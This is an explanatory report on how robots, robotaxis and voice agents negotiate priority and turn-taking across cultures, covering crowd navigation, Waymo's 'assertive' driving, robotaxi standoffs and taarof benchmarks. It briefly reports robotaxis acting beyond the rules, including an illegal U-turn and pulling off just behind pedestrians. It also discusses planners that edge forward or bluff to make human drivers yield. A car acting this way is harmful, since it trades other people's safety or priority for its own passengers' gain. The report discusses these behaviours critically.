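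Suppose the planner accepts a route only if the collision risk is below 5%, and each person nearby has a 2% chance of walking into that route. With two people, the risk is about 4% and the robot goes. With three, it is 5.9% and the robot waits. The risk also grows the further ahead the robot looks, because its predictions of where each person will be become less certain.

Trautman (2013) argues in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that even perfect predictions of people's paths would not be enough for a robot to navigate a crowd well. If several people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, their predicted paths leave no gap, so the robot has to go round the whole group, even though they might have been willing to let it through. Detours can also be dangerous, and in one cafeteria run the robot hit a wall while trying to make way.

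The mistake is to predict people's paths as if the robot weren't there. People get through crowds because everyone makes a little room. Trautman's method therefore predicts the robot's path and everyone else's together. It starts with how likely each path would be on its own, then multiplies by a factor for every pair at every moment:

1 − α × e^(−d/(2h²))

Here d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the method penalises closeness. With α = 0.99, h = 0.5 and d in metres, the factor is 0.34 for two people 20 centimetres apart and 0.87 at one metre. In the most probable set of paths, two people walking side by side might each drift outwards while the robot passes between them. The robot takes the first step of its own path in that set, then looks again and recalculates.

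In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. Over about three months, they completed 488 runs in which a robot travelled 6 metres through whoever was there. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, the best version of the method did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that expected no cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A third planner, which only reacted to nearby obstacles, failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

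People can make room only for a robot they notice. The team's first robot was a camera and a laptop on a low base, and diners hardly saw it in denser crowds. The researchers built it up to the size of a human torso and gave it a sun hat and a tablet for a face, and people responded well. An operator also had to stay within a few metres of the robot on every run, which probably influenced the crowd.

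The method depends on people cooperating as it predicts, and Trautman and colleagues accept that their predictions are presumably not quite right. A robot that expects a gap might push into people who don't intend to make one, and diners in another country might make less room than these did. *Frozone* (2020) is more cautious. Its robot works out where it is likely to freeze and avoids that area, which reduces freezing but cannot prevent it entirely without people's help.

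### Will people exploit cars that always stop?

Yielding every time could also change how people behave. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) uses the game of chicken to argue that pedestrians will take advantage of driverless cars. In his Planetizen summary, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, he says that on most streets today pedestrians give way to cars even when they have priority, because they have far more to lose in a collision and the driver might be drunk or not looking.

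Suppose a pedestrian considers being hit 100,000 times as bad as having to wait. Stepping out then makes sense only if the chance that the driver won't stop is below 1 in 100,000. A pedestrian can't be that sure a stranger will stop, but might be that sure a driverless car will. Millard-Ball imagines people crossing wherever they like, even in the middle of a block. According to UC Santa Cruz, his model suggests that this could encourage neighbourhoods designed around pedestrians, but would also slow driverless cars in city traffic and might put people off using them.

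Millard-Ball's argument holds only if the car has enough room to brake, as he notes, and the pedestrian recognises that it is driverless. Delaying a robotaxi also delays its passengers and any human drivers behind it, who may object, so a social norm could restrain people who have nothing to fear from the car.

"Exploit" is also the wrong word for part of what he predicts. A pedestrian who now dares to use their priority at a crossing is only taking what the law already gives them, though passengers may find it a nuisance. The word fits better when someone walks out in the middle of a block because they know the car will stop.

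Millard-Ball had not tried the theory himself when he spoke to UC Santa Cruz for *Driving change*. He joked that he wanted to step in front of a driverless car but always saw them too late.

The other evidence is indirect. In the Beijing crossing game, people scored more than the collision-averse agents, but they didn't know they were playing against cautious programs. In the New York simulator study by Yang and colleagues, drivers knew they would meet driverless cars, and they were *more* hesitant with the car that was meant to yield every time. This doesn't refute Millard-Ball, because that car crept forward without making clear that it would yield. It also looked the same as the other cars, which arrived in random order, so drivers couldn't learn which one was safe to ignore.

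One participant in that study described meeting Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco. This driver usually tries to yield, and so did the Waymo, so the two "stopped and stared at each other for up to 30 seconds." Although the driver eventually went first, this was a standoff caused by both sides yielding rather than a case of exploitation. A proper test of exploitation would compare how often people step or pull out in front of recognisable robotaxis and ordinary cars at the same places, and again after a year or two, when people have learned how the robotaxis behave.

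### Edging forward

A car can also edge forward and see what happens before deciding whether to wait or go. Suppose a driverless car thinks there is a 50% chance that Ben will yield. If Ben intends to yield, he slows 90% of the time when the car edges forward. If he doesn't, he slows only 10% of the time. Seeing him slow once makes the car 90% sure that he will yield, which isn't enough on the narrow street. If it edges forward again and he slows again, it is 98.8% sure, just above the threshold. The second response counts in full only if it is a new reaction rather than a continuation of the first.

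Edging forward also influences the other driver. Yang and colleagues describe work by Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), *Planning for autonomous cars that leverage effects on human actions*, in which a car's planner takes this influence into account. The planner assumes that the human driver will choose whatever is best for themselves, given what the car does. It learns what the driver wants by inverse reinforcement learning. It can then compare its own options by the response each would produce:

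car's plan = the action r that maximises R_car(r, h(r))

h(r) = the driver's best response to r

In user studies, Sadigh and colleagues confirmed that such a car could influence what people did.

The car's choice depends heavily on how Ben responds. Suppose he would normally go first, leaving the car to wait 5 seconds. Edging forward takes the car 1 second and makes Ben yield 80% of the time, which delays him 5 seconds. If he doesn't yield, the car waits another 5 seconds. Edging therefore delays the car 2 seconds on average instead of 5, so a planner that minimizes only the car's delay will choose it. But Ben's average delay rises from zero to 4 seconds, and the total rises from 5 seconds to 6. The car would wait if its planner gave Ben's delay more than three-quarters of the weight it gives the car's, which corresponds to a social value orientation above about 37°.

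Some people may therefore object that such planners treat others as objects to be steered. The car considers Ben's wishes only to predict how he will respond, then picks the action that is best for itself. In virtual bargaining, it would instead look for what both drivers would agree to.

On the other hand, human drivers edge forward too, and any movement near another person influences them. Edging forward seems fair if the car has a reasonable claim to go and is showing that it intends to. It is harder to defend as a bluff, when the car would have stopped anyway and moves only to make Ben brake. Bluffing may also stop working once drivers learn that the car always backs down, since they can then ignore it, as Millard-Ball's pedestrians ignore a car that is sure to stop.

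Edging forward can also confuse people, as the slowly rolling car did in New York. A short, distinct movement followed by a pause would probably be easier to understand than a steady creep.

### Does it help to respond as people do?

Yang and colleagues compared the always-yielding car with one that never yielded and one that responded to the driver. They trained the responsive car on earlier encounters between pairs of human drivers. As the car approached, a neural network repeatedly computed whether the car should cross, and the car kept slowing until the output was yes.

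The 50 drivers met each car at four junctions, which had no traffic lights and had yield signs on both approaches. The simulator matched the car's speed to the driver's so that they arrived at about the same time. The researchers analysed the 544 of 600 encounters in which the driver had noticed the other car. After each one, drivers rated their hesitance, relaxation and stress on five-point scales.

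| Rating | Responsive car compared with always-yielding car | Responsive car compared with never-yielding car | Effect size of the car's behaviour (partial η²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitance | 0.39 lower | No significant difference | 0.025 |
| Relaxation | 0.55 higher | 0.90 higher | 0.180 |
| Stress | 0.49 lower | 0.78 lower | 0.151 |

Partial η² is the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains, excluding variation explained by the other factors. By a common rule of thumb, 0.01 is small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large. The car's behaviour had a large effect on relaxation and stress, but only a small one on hesitance. The junction had little effect on relaxation or stress (0.017 for each).

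The responsive car reduced hesitance no more than the never-yielding one did. Yang and colleagues conclude that drivers hesitate less when a car's intentions are clear, whether or not it behaves as people expect. A few drivers appreciated the car that never yielded. One said yielding to it took little thought because it was "firmly deciding to go". But most of the 34 drivers who commented on it were critical, and 20 used words like "aggressive".

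In Yang and colleagues' figures, the never-yielding car was 0.29 points more stressful than the always-yielding one, and less relaxing, although they write that the two were equally stressful. Drivers seem to have preferred an unclear car to a pushy one.

The study doesn't show that yielding every time is a bad policy. A car that stopped well short of the junction and waited might have scored much better than one that crept forward. The study also relies on drivers' own reports. The simulator recorded how the cars moved, but the paper leaves the analysis of those recordings for later work, so it doesn't show which car got through faster or had fewer close calls.

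Drivers can find a car's behavior familiar without welcoming it. On a scale from 0 to 10 for resembling real traffic, drivers rated the responsive car 8.3 and the never-yielding car 7.4. One driver arrived first, but the never-yielding car went through anyway. That driver reported the highest levels of stress and hesitance, yet rated the car 10 for familiarity. An agent that copied everything typical of New York driving would also copy this failure to yield. Yang and colleagues expect their responsive car to do less well in a place with a different driving culture, where its New York driving style might be unfamiliar.

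### Waymo's "confidently assertive" cars

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has made its cars yield less readily. Bindley (2025), in the Wall Street Journal report *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, writes that they were once the politest drivers in San Francisco. If a Waymo and another car reached a stop sign together, the Waymo waited. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told the newspaper that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in such a busy city, because overly passive cars become disruptive.

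This supports part of Millard-Ball's argument, since cautious cars turned out to be at a disadvantage in city traffic. But Ludwick didn't say that people were exploiting them, and a car can hold up traffic without being exploited, by waiting too long behind a parked van.

Jennifer Jeffries, who has spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos, was in one that waited several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. She used to avoid taking Waymos downtown, but now finds that they manoeuvre at least as well as an Uber driver. She says they pass closer to other cars than a person would, and she sometimes thinks, "Ooh that was really close."

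People outside the cars had more doubts. Marc Schreiber was startled when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had cleared its front on a crosswalk. He preferred the cars when they kept strictly to the rules. Sophia Yen followed two Waymos that changed lanes together in a tunnel where she had never seen anyone change lanes, and compared them to an aggressive New York taxi driver. Cossette Drossler doesn't want to be stuck behind a Waymo that stops completely on an empty street, but she doesn't entirely trust one to judge when it would be safe not to stop. Waymo says its cars are designed to stop fully.

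"Assertive" covers several changes, which don't all need the same justification. Taking your turn at a stop sign makes you easier to predict and takes nothing from other people that they were entitled to. Bindley also describes a Waymo at a four-way stop that set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. This sounds like piggybacking, which drivers generally accept. Driving off just behind a pedestrian is different because it reduces the pedestrian's safety margin to save the passenger a second or so. Breaking traffic law, as one Waymo did with an illegal U-turn, raises further questions.

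The published crash figures don't suggest that the cars have become more dangerous. Bindley reports Waymo's claim that its cars had 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, at a time when they had driven 100 million miles without a driver. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) gives 95% over 271 million miles. If Waymo made both comparisons in the same way, the later miles were safer than the earlier ones. But many things changed in that year besides the cars' assertiveness, including where they drove. Schreiber was also worried about how close the car came and how soon it moved, and serious injuries are too rare and extreme to measure that.

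### When robotaxis meet each other

Greater assertiveness didn't prevent standoffs. In December 2025, three Waymos blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco until an employee arrived, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo Three Way Is Not As Thrilling At It Sounds*. CarExpert's *Video shows why robotaxis won't be replacing regular drivers anytime soon* reports that two of them had hit each other on the narrow street and the third got stuck behind them. The collision may explain why they didn't move, since there is good reason for a car to wait for help after a crash.

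In October 2026, robotaxis from three companies got stuck in Austin, Texas. The fullest account, 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), is a Chinese-language news site's repost of an article based on a social media video. On a narrow street with cars parked on both sides, a Waymo met an Amazon Zoox head-on, and a Tesla Cybercab also became involved. According to the person filming, the Waymo kept inching forward and wouldn't give way. The Cybercab tried reversing to let the other car through, but several moves back and forth didn't end the deadlock. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, posted video of a standoff between the same three makes a day earlier. Neither account reports how long it lasted or how it ended.

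The article blames the companies' separate algorithms, which can't negotiate priority with one another as people would through eye contact, gestures or a tacit understanding. This is only partly convincing. People settle most encounters by movement, which robotaxis can use too, and the cars in San Francisco all came from one company. In Austin, one car was reportedly pressing on while another backed up, which is normally how a standoff ends. The third vehicle may have left too little room, or the Cybercab may have kept recalculating its path, reversing until it detected a gap and then driving forward again.

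Choosing at random could also help, and is much safer once two cars have stopped than while they are moving. If a separate coin toss decides whether each car reverses, there is a 50% chance that exactly one does. After five tries, there is only about a 3% chance that they are still stuck, as long as there is room and the car that reverses keeps going until the other has passed.

A week later, a Cybercab passenger in Austin photographed a different kind of standoff. Alvarez reports that a Waymo turned right into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with the Cybercab, while a second Waymo pulled up behind the Cybercab. There was little to negotiate, because the first Waymo was in the wrong lane and the Cybercab had no room to reverse. A human driver in the second Waymo might have seen the problem and backed up to let the Cybercab out.

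Such meetings between robotaxis will become more common as fleets grow. If every company doubled its fleet in the same area, they would roughly quadruple. The companies could agree on a rule, for example that the car nearer a passing place reverses, and have their cars message each other by radio, but that wouldn't help when a robotaxi meets a human driver.

### Narrow streets in London and Tokyo

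London has many narrow streets where this can be tested. The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets* (2026) describes a medieval layout full of cars, buses, cyclists and jaywalking pedestrians. CBS News' *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel* (2026) calls the city Uber's biggest real-world challenge yet.

London's first robotaxis still have a human driver, so the service doesn't yet test whether a car can settle priority alone. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that the law requires the driver because the cars, which use technology from the British company Wayve, are licensed as private hire vehicles. If one gets through a narrow street smoothly, the person in the seat may have taken over, or an oncoming driver may have responded to that person's face or hands.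 To separate these possibilities, Wayve would need to report how often its cars met an oncoming vehicle where only one could pass, who gave way, and how often the human stepped in.

Waymo briefed reporters in Japan in August 2026 on its technology and its progress there. ケータイ Watch's *「Waymo」の自動運転技術のカギは“検証のループ”、ソフトウェア担当がそのしくみを解説* (2026) presents a "loop of verification" as the key to Waymo's self-driving technology. Such a loop could help on Tokyo's back streets, but only if it checks both whether the car avoided a crash and whether it yielded when local drivers expected it to.

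## Can language models take turns and defer politely?

Drivers settle who goes first mostly by moving. In conversation, people have to settle who has the floor, the accepted right to speak, because two people who talk at once can't both be heard for long. *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, 1974) compares taking turns at talk with regulating traffic at junctions and serving customers in a shop.

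### How speakers allocate turns

Sacks and colleagues worked from recordings of everyday talk. Speakers build a turn from units, such as a word, a clause or a sentence, and listeners can usually tell in advance where a unit will end. At the end of each unit, these rules apply in order:

1. If the speaker has chosen who goes next, for example by asking someone a question, that person has the right and the duty to speak.
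2. If not, anyone may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn.
3. If nobody starts, the speaker may go on, and the rules apply again at the end of the next unit.

Giving the turn to whoever starts first resembles priority by order of arrival. It rewards starting early, so two people sometimes begin together, and one usually stops almost at once. People who collide in conversation lose only a few words, so they can act on a much weaker guess than a driver on a narrow street can.

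Some communities allocate turns differently. Sacks and colleagues quote the anthropologist Ethel Albert's 1964 account of Burundi, where people in a group spoke strictly in order of rank. A nephew who was older than his uncle still spoke after him. The second speaker began by agreeing with the first and praising his wisdom, but could then argue the opposite without causing offence. An agent that waited for a gap and started first would break the rank order, and one that took the opening agreement literally would misunderstand the second speaker.

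### Similar rules at different speeds

Stivers and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, compared ten languages, including those of small indigenous communities. Speakers of all ten avoided talking over each other and kept the silences between turns short, but the average gap varied. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* reports that answers to yes-or-no questions came after an average of 7 milliseconds in Japanese and 469 in Danish, with an overall mean of 208. Stivers and colleagues believe people are so sensitive to tempo that these small differences can make another community's way of talking seem fundamentally different.

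The full range may be wider. *Expanded transition spaces* cites an average gap of 0.75 seconds between question and answer in Garrwa, an Australian Aboriginal language. That is about 50% longer than in the slowest of the ten languages, but it comes from only 62 exchanges and a different method. *Human turn-taking development* summarises a later study of 24 languages that found an average of 0.059 seconds, so the average gap probably depends on which exchanges researchers measure as well as on the language.

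According to *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language*, finding a word and preparing to say it takes more than 600 milliseconds. Someone who answers after a gap of only 200 milliseconds must therefore have started preparing while the other person was still talking.

### How does a voice agent know when to speak?

The simplest voice agents wait for a fixed period of silence before speaking. Bayrak, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* that such an agent either interrupts people who pause mid-sentence or replies late to people who have finished.

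An agent can't reliably tell that someone has finished speaking by waiting for a fixed length of silence. *TurnBench* (Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues, 2026) measured the silences in 30 hours of English conversation between pairs of voice actors. When the second speaker waited for the first to stop, the median gap was 0.38 seconds. The median pause within one person's turn was longer, at 0.51 seconds. An agent that spoke after half a second of silence would therefore interrupt at about half of the pauses within a turn.

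The choice resembles the one on the narrow street. Let p be the probability that the user has finished, I the cost of interrupting, and W the cost of waiting a little longer for someone who has finished. The agent should speak when

p > I/(I + W)

If interrupting is three times as bad as the extra wait, the agent needs to be more than 75% sure the person has finished before it speaks. The same silence should make it less sure in a community where people often take long pauses.

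Newer systems estimate this probability from the words, the sound of the voice or both. One approach, voice activity projection (VAP), continuously predicts whether each person is about to speak. Full-duplex models can listen while they talk, so they can react when someone interrupts.

Jiang and colleagues tested 14 systems, and the table shows six of them. Responding within three seconds counted as detecting the end of a turn, and treating a pause as the end counted as a false alarm.

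| System | Turn ends detected | False alarms at pauses | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, silence only | 95.5% | 52.5% | 0.28 s |
| OpenAI, silence and meaning | 30.3% | 1.8% | 0.79 s |
| Kyutai SVAD | 77.3% | 5.9% | 1.01 s |
| VAP | 84.5% | 5.5% | 0.37 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Live | 65.7% | 2.2% | 1.23 s |
| Moshi | 23.3% | 4.4% | 0.70 s |

OpenAI's two settings show the trade-off. The first rarely misses the end of a turn but interrupts half the pauses, while the second hardly ever interrupts but usually fails to respond in time. VAP comes closest to responding quickly without interrupting. The human listeners were still faster, starting a median of 0.15 seconds before the other person finished, excluding interruptions. No system did this without many false alarms.

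The full-duplex models Gemini and Moshi took the place of one speaker and listened to a recording of the other. Gemini's delay therefore includes the time taken to generate its reply and send it over the network. The recorded speaker couldn't stop for the model or answer it, just as a driver replayed from a recording can't brake for a simulated car.

### When should the agent stop talking?

An agent must also decide whether to yield when the user makes a sound. Listeners often say "mm-hm" to show they are paying attention, without wanting the floor. Linguists call these sounds backchannels. Jiang and colleagues point out that a backchannel and an interruption can't be told apart when they begin.

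OpenAI's silence-only setting reacted within about 0.2 seconds and caught 99% of interruptions, but it also reacted to 46% of backchannels and other noises. VAP waited about a second and caught 94.5%, with 10.7% false alarms. The people in the recordings kept talking for a median of 1.48 seconds after somebody cut in, so an agent that stopped after about a second might seem no less willing to yield than a person.

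Every system made more of these false alarms in casual conversation than in arguments, because friends chatting produce more backchannels such as "mm-hm". An agent that falls silent at each one yields unnecessarily, like a car that stops for a pedestrian who is only standing on the pavement, and the listener has to ask it to go on.

### Does turn-taking transfer to other languages?

The sounds that mark the end of a speaker's turn seem to transfer well across languages. In *Towards Multilingual End-of-Turn Detection using Frozen Speech Encoders*, Sharon, Hacioglu and Stolcke (2026) used telephone calls in English, Spanish, German, Mandarin and Japanese. They trained a small detector on top of an unchanged speech model, using one language at a time, and tested it on all five.

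Their measure, AUC, is the probability that the detector gives a higher score to a moment at the end of a turn than to one in the middle. Testing the detector on an unfamiliar language lowered AUC by only 0.017 on average. Withholding the audio that came next, as in a live call, lowered it by about 0.07. Sharon and colleagues had expected Mandarin to be difficult because it uses pitch to distinguish words, but it was not.

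They excluded turns that ended while the other person was already talking, about 40% of the total in English and 55% in Japanese, so the result doesn't cover this kind of overlap. Even if an agent can detect that a turn has ended, it still has to learn how soon local people expect an answer.

Models that use words to detect the end of a turn may need more training on local conversations. Bayrak and colleagues found that a text model trained on Turkish conversations separated turn ends from pauses better than a general Turkish language model or a commercial multilingual detector. Adding the timing of the current speaker's speech improved the model further. *DuplexGen* (2026) warns that models trained only on conversations between people may learn general timing without the norms of a particular situation. For example, a caller reading out a card number probably expects the agent to wait through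 long pauses.

The results for full-duplex models are more confusing. *M3-DuplexBench* (Fukuda, Ando and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models started talking when a speaker had finished and when the speaker had only paused. A good model starts much more often after the speaker has finished, so a larger difference between the two rates is better. The last column shows this difference when the model received both sides of the real conversation up to that point, instead of its own earlier replies.

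| Model | Spoke at turn ends | Spoke during pauses | Difference | Difference with the real conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex (English) | 89.2% | 33.3% | 55.9 | 66.9 |
| Moshi (English) | 73.1% | 25.5% | 47.6 | 54.0 |
| J-Moshi (Japanese) | 31.5% | 22.8% | 8.7 | 26.8 |
| LLM-jp-Moshi (Japanese) | 84.0% | 69.1% | 14.9 | 61.6 |

Fukuda and colleagues conclude that the Japanese models distinguish turn ends from pauses less well. But the last column shows that LLM-jp-Moshi did better than the English Moshi. Much of its apparent weakness arose because the recorded speaker was answering somebody else, so the speaker's words didn't match the model's own replies. J-Moshi was weak in both tests. The results can't show that Japanese turn-taking is harder for AI, because they cover only two Japanese models and the recordings differed between languages.

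Commercial agents also behave differently across languages. For *τ-Multilingual*, Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues (2026) ran 4,500 calls in six languages between simulated customers and agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The agents talked over the customer in 78.0% of English calls and 90.9% of Mandarin calls. They replied late, missed a reply or failed to yield in 27.8% of English calls and 46.3% of Korean calls. Average delays ranged from 1.1 to 1.8 seconds, more than twice the average gap in Danish.

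The agents also completed fewer tasks in Korean and Mandarin, but this is weaker evidence about turn-taking, because many calls failed when an agent looked up a customer with the family name and given name in the wrong order. Ray and colleagues caution that their simulated callers may not reproduce human timing.

The native speakers who reviewed the calls also noticed errors that could make an agent rude even when it spoke at the right moment. Agents left out honorifics in Korean, mixed formal and informal address in Portuguese, and used unsuitable titles in Mandarin.

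### Is there a universal theory of politeness?

The best-known theory of politeness comes from Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, who published it in 1978 and revised it in their book *Politeness* (1987). They argue that everyone has "face", which includes a wish for approval and a wish to act without interference. A customer who asks to go ahead in a queue threatens the second wish. The seriousness of the threat is

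W = D + P + R

Here D is the social distance between the two people, P is the listener's power over the speaker, and R is how big an imposition the request is in their culture. The larger W is, the more indirect the speaker should be. A customer might say "Let me in, I've only got milk" to a friend, but apologise and explain at length to a senior colleague.

Critics such as Yoshiko Matsumoto and Sachiko Ide objected that the theory generalises from a Western idea of individuals protecting their freedom. Japanese speakers choose honorifics to fit their relationship with the listener even when they aren't asking for anything. Brown and Levinson can reply that D, P and R vary between cultures, but an agent couldn't use a single politeness score to decide whether to accept an offer the first time or the third.

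### When "no" doesn't mean no

Taarof, a Persian system of ritual politeness, is difficult because people often don't mean literally what they say. For example, a boss in an Iranian office might offer an employee coffee while pouring some. The employee is expected to decline at first, even if they want a cup, and accepts when the boss offers again. If the boss took the first answer literally, the employee wouldn't get the coffee they wanted.

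Offers can be ritual too. Under taarof, an Iranian custom of politeness, a passenger is expected to insist on paying when a taxi driver says "Be my guest this time". *We Politely Insist* (Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that taarof also governs who goes first, as when people offer each other their places in queues or invite others to go through a door before them.

A first refusal therefore carries little information where people often refuse out of politeness. In an invented example, a robot offers its place in a queue to someone who has a 50% chance of wanting it, and people who don't want it always refuse. If only 5% of people who want the place refuse it, a refusal leaves about a 5% chance that the person wants it. If 90% of them refuse at first out of politeness, the chance is still 47%. If only 20% of those polite refusers would also refuse a second offer,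 a second refusal lowers the chance to 15%.

So the robot should ask again in Iran, but the same persistence can offend people elsewhere. When Sadr and colleagues asked people to respond to a host in Iran who had already offered chocolate several times and would not accept a refusal, one non-Iranian wrote, "Excuse me? I said no!"

### How well do models understand taarof?

Sadr and colleagues built TaarofBench, a set of 450 role-plays on 12 topics, including gifts, invitations, payment and compliments. They wrote 150 scenarios, and GPT-4 produced two variations of each. Five native Persian speakers reviewed them all. Taarof is appropriate in 70% of the scenarios and out of place in the rest. In one where it is out of place, an employee brings a traditional tea for everyone, and the chief executive could seem disrespectful by declining it.

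Each model read a scenario in English and gave one reply. GPT-4 then judged whether the reply met the written expectation, and agreed with human judgements in 94% of a sample of 50. Thirty-three people also answered 30 of the scenarios. They were 11 native Persian speakers, 11 heritage speakers, who have a family connection to the language, and 11 non-Iranians.

| Who replied | Correct when taarof was expected | Correct when it was not |
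|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five language models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama trained further on Persian text. When taarof was expected, they scored 40 to 48 percentage points below native speakers and did about as well as non-Iranians or slightly worse. Even native speakers missed the expected answer almost one time in five, so the benchmark doesn't capture everything Iranians consider acceptable. All five models date from 2024, and the scores may greatly underestimate how well models from late 2026 would do.

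The models were usually polite in a general sense, but they often missed what taarof required. An automatic classifier rated 84.5% of Llama's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% were appropriate when taarof was expected. In one scenario, a coworker offers to share lunch and the model replies that it would love to try some, which is friendly but skips the refusal that taarof calls for. The gap supports the objection to a universal standard of politeness, although the classifier does not test Brown and Levinson's theory.

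Models could also give the right answer for the wrong reason. On a crowded bus with one free seat, Claude correctly refused a woman's offer of the seat, but explained that "Ladies should be offered a seat", although the expected behaviour was the same for men and women. GPT-4o met the expectation in 43.6% of cases when the user was a woman and 30.9% when the user was a man, and Claude showed a similar gap.

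### Can models learn taarof?

Where taarof was expected, switching to Persian raised accuracy by 33.1 points for GPT-4o, 32.0 for DeepSeek, 25.2 for Claude, 12.8 for Llama and 11.0 for Dorna. The larger models had evidently learned more about taarof than their English responses reflected. But language is an imperfect guide to locale. An Iranian host may speak English to a foreign guest and still expect taarof, and a Persian speaker in Toronto may not.

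Sadr and colleagues also trained Llama on 345 of the scenarios and tested it on the other 105. Before training, it gave the expected reply in 37.2% of the test cases that called for taarof, and putting 12 examples in the prompt raised this to 57.6%. Supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to reproduce good replies, raised the score to 59.0%. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches it to prefer a good reply to a bad one, raised the score to 79.5%, close to that of native speakers.

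The model trained with DPO also did slightly better when taarof was out of place (19 of 27 cases, up from 17), so it hadn't simply learned to refuse everything. The model trained with supervised fine-tuning seems to have relied partly on memory, since it scored 93.5% on the scenarios it had trained on.

Training may not have brought Llama close to native understanding. GPT-4 wrote some of the training replies and also graded the test, so the model may have learned to produce replies that GPT-4 rates highly. The scenarios also cover only 30 types of taarof, most of which probably appear in both training and testing. In one test of the DPO model, a friend offers to buy popcorn at a cinema, and the model insists on paying because the friend is "a guest in our home". This reply met the test's expectation, but an Iranian would be unlikely to say it there.

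Each test also ends after one reply, so a model can pass by insisting that someone else go through the door first, even if it would never stop insisting. A better test would continue the exchange and check whether the model offers again after a ritual refusal, accepts when it should, and stops when the other person really means no. According to sources cited by Sadr and colleagues, Persian speakers sometimes reject the ritual at the start to invite a sincere answer, and an agent could learn to do the same.

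### Can an agent bargain for priority?

When an opening offer doesn't settle who goes first, an agent can negotiate aloud. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT ran the largest experiment on AI negotiators, a competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025). Participants wrote prompts for AI agents, which then held more than 180,000 negotiations with one another. Warmer agents tended to get better results on all the main measures, and dominant agents were especially good at claiming a larger share. Agents that expressed gratitude and asked questions were also more likely to reach a deal.

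A delivery robot that needs to get past someone might therefore do well to ask pleasantly. But the competition was between AI agents, and a person in a hurry may find a chatty robot irritating. The agents could also compromise on a price, whereas only one party can go through a narrow gap first. The robot and the person would have to trade something else, such as who goes first next time, which is difficult for strangers because they may never meet again.

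Talking also takes time. A conversational turn lasts about two seconds. With the delays Ray and colleagues measured, an offer, a counter-offer and an acceptance would take an agent and a person 7 to 8 seconds. On the narrow street, yielding causes a delay of 5 seconds and a standoff causes one of 15. Bargaining aloud would therefore make sense only after both had stopped, or where people have more time, such as in a queue or when booking a shared lift.

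A bargain between a robot and the third customer in a queue can still be unfair to everyone further back, who took no part in it. Researchers could test this by having a robot make the same request warmly or bluntly in real queues and recording whether the person asked agrees and whether anyone behind them objects.

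## What if the local convention is unsafe, unlawful or unfair?

An agent that has learned a convention perfectly can still do harm by following it. Some conventions are unlawful but ease traffic, some make collisions more likely, and some favour one group of people over another.

The Pittsburgh left is illegal but eases traffic. The first driver waiting to turn left clears the junction at once instead of holding up everyone behind, and oncoming drivers lose only a second or two. It can endanger pedestrians, who may already be crossing the street that the car turns into.

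An agent could follow this custom when it is the oncoming car by letting the other driver turn first, since drivers are generally free to give up their priority. But to make the turn itself, it would have to take priority that the law gives to the oncoming driver. A cautious designer might therefore let the car yield to a Pittsburgh left but never make one, even though this would sometimes delay its passengers and the drivers behind it.

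Drivers in the Czech city of Olomouc often failed to yield at zebra crossings, a dangerous custom that an agent shouldn't copy but still needs to know about. If the agent's car stops and a driver in the next lane doesn't, a pedestrian who trusts the stopped car may walk in front of the other one.

### Should an agent adapt or keep to the law?

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) asked 18 specialists, 12 from universities and six from industry, what an automated vehicle should consider when planning a manoeuvre, and reported the results in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*. Two of the specialists had different views of local custom.

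One expert, a social scientist in the Netherlands, wanted vehicles to adapt to regional habits, including who customarily yields. This expert thought that Dutch and American cyclists may care equally about avoiding harm but follow different local practices at pedestrian crossings. Suryana and colleagues explain that, on this view, adapting helps a vehicle coordinate better with other road users and shows respect for their norms.

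The other, an American safety consultant, argued that vehicles should obey the law even where drivers routinely ignore it, for example at roundabouts. Several other experts also treated the law as a baseline. They said obeying it meets public expectations, makes a vehicle predictable and gives a clear standard when the right choice is uncertain.

The two positions are closer than they look. The safety consultant would also let a vehicle depart from the speed limit to match surrounding traffic if keeping to the limit would be more dangerous. The social scientist was talking about customs of yielding and did not defend dangerous ones. Both might accept a rule to follow local custom unless it makes a collision more likely. They might still disagree about the Pittsburgh left, where drivers break the law for convenience.

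Predictability can be a reason to follow either the law or the local convention. Obeying the law makes a car predictable only where other people expect it to obey. If local drivers roll through a stop sign, the driver behind may not expect a full stop. The agent can reduce the risk of being hit from behind by braking early and gently, while still stopping fully.

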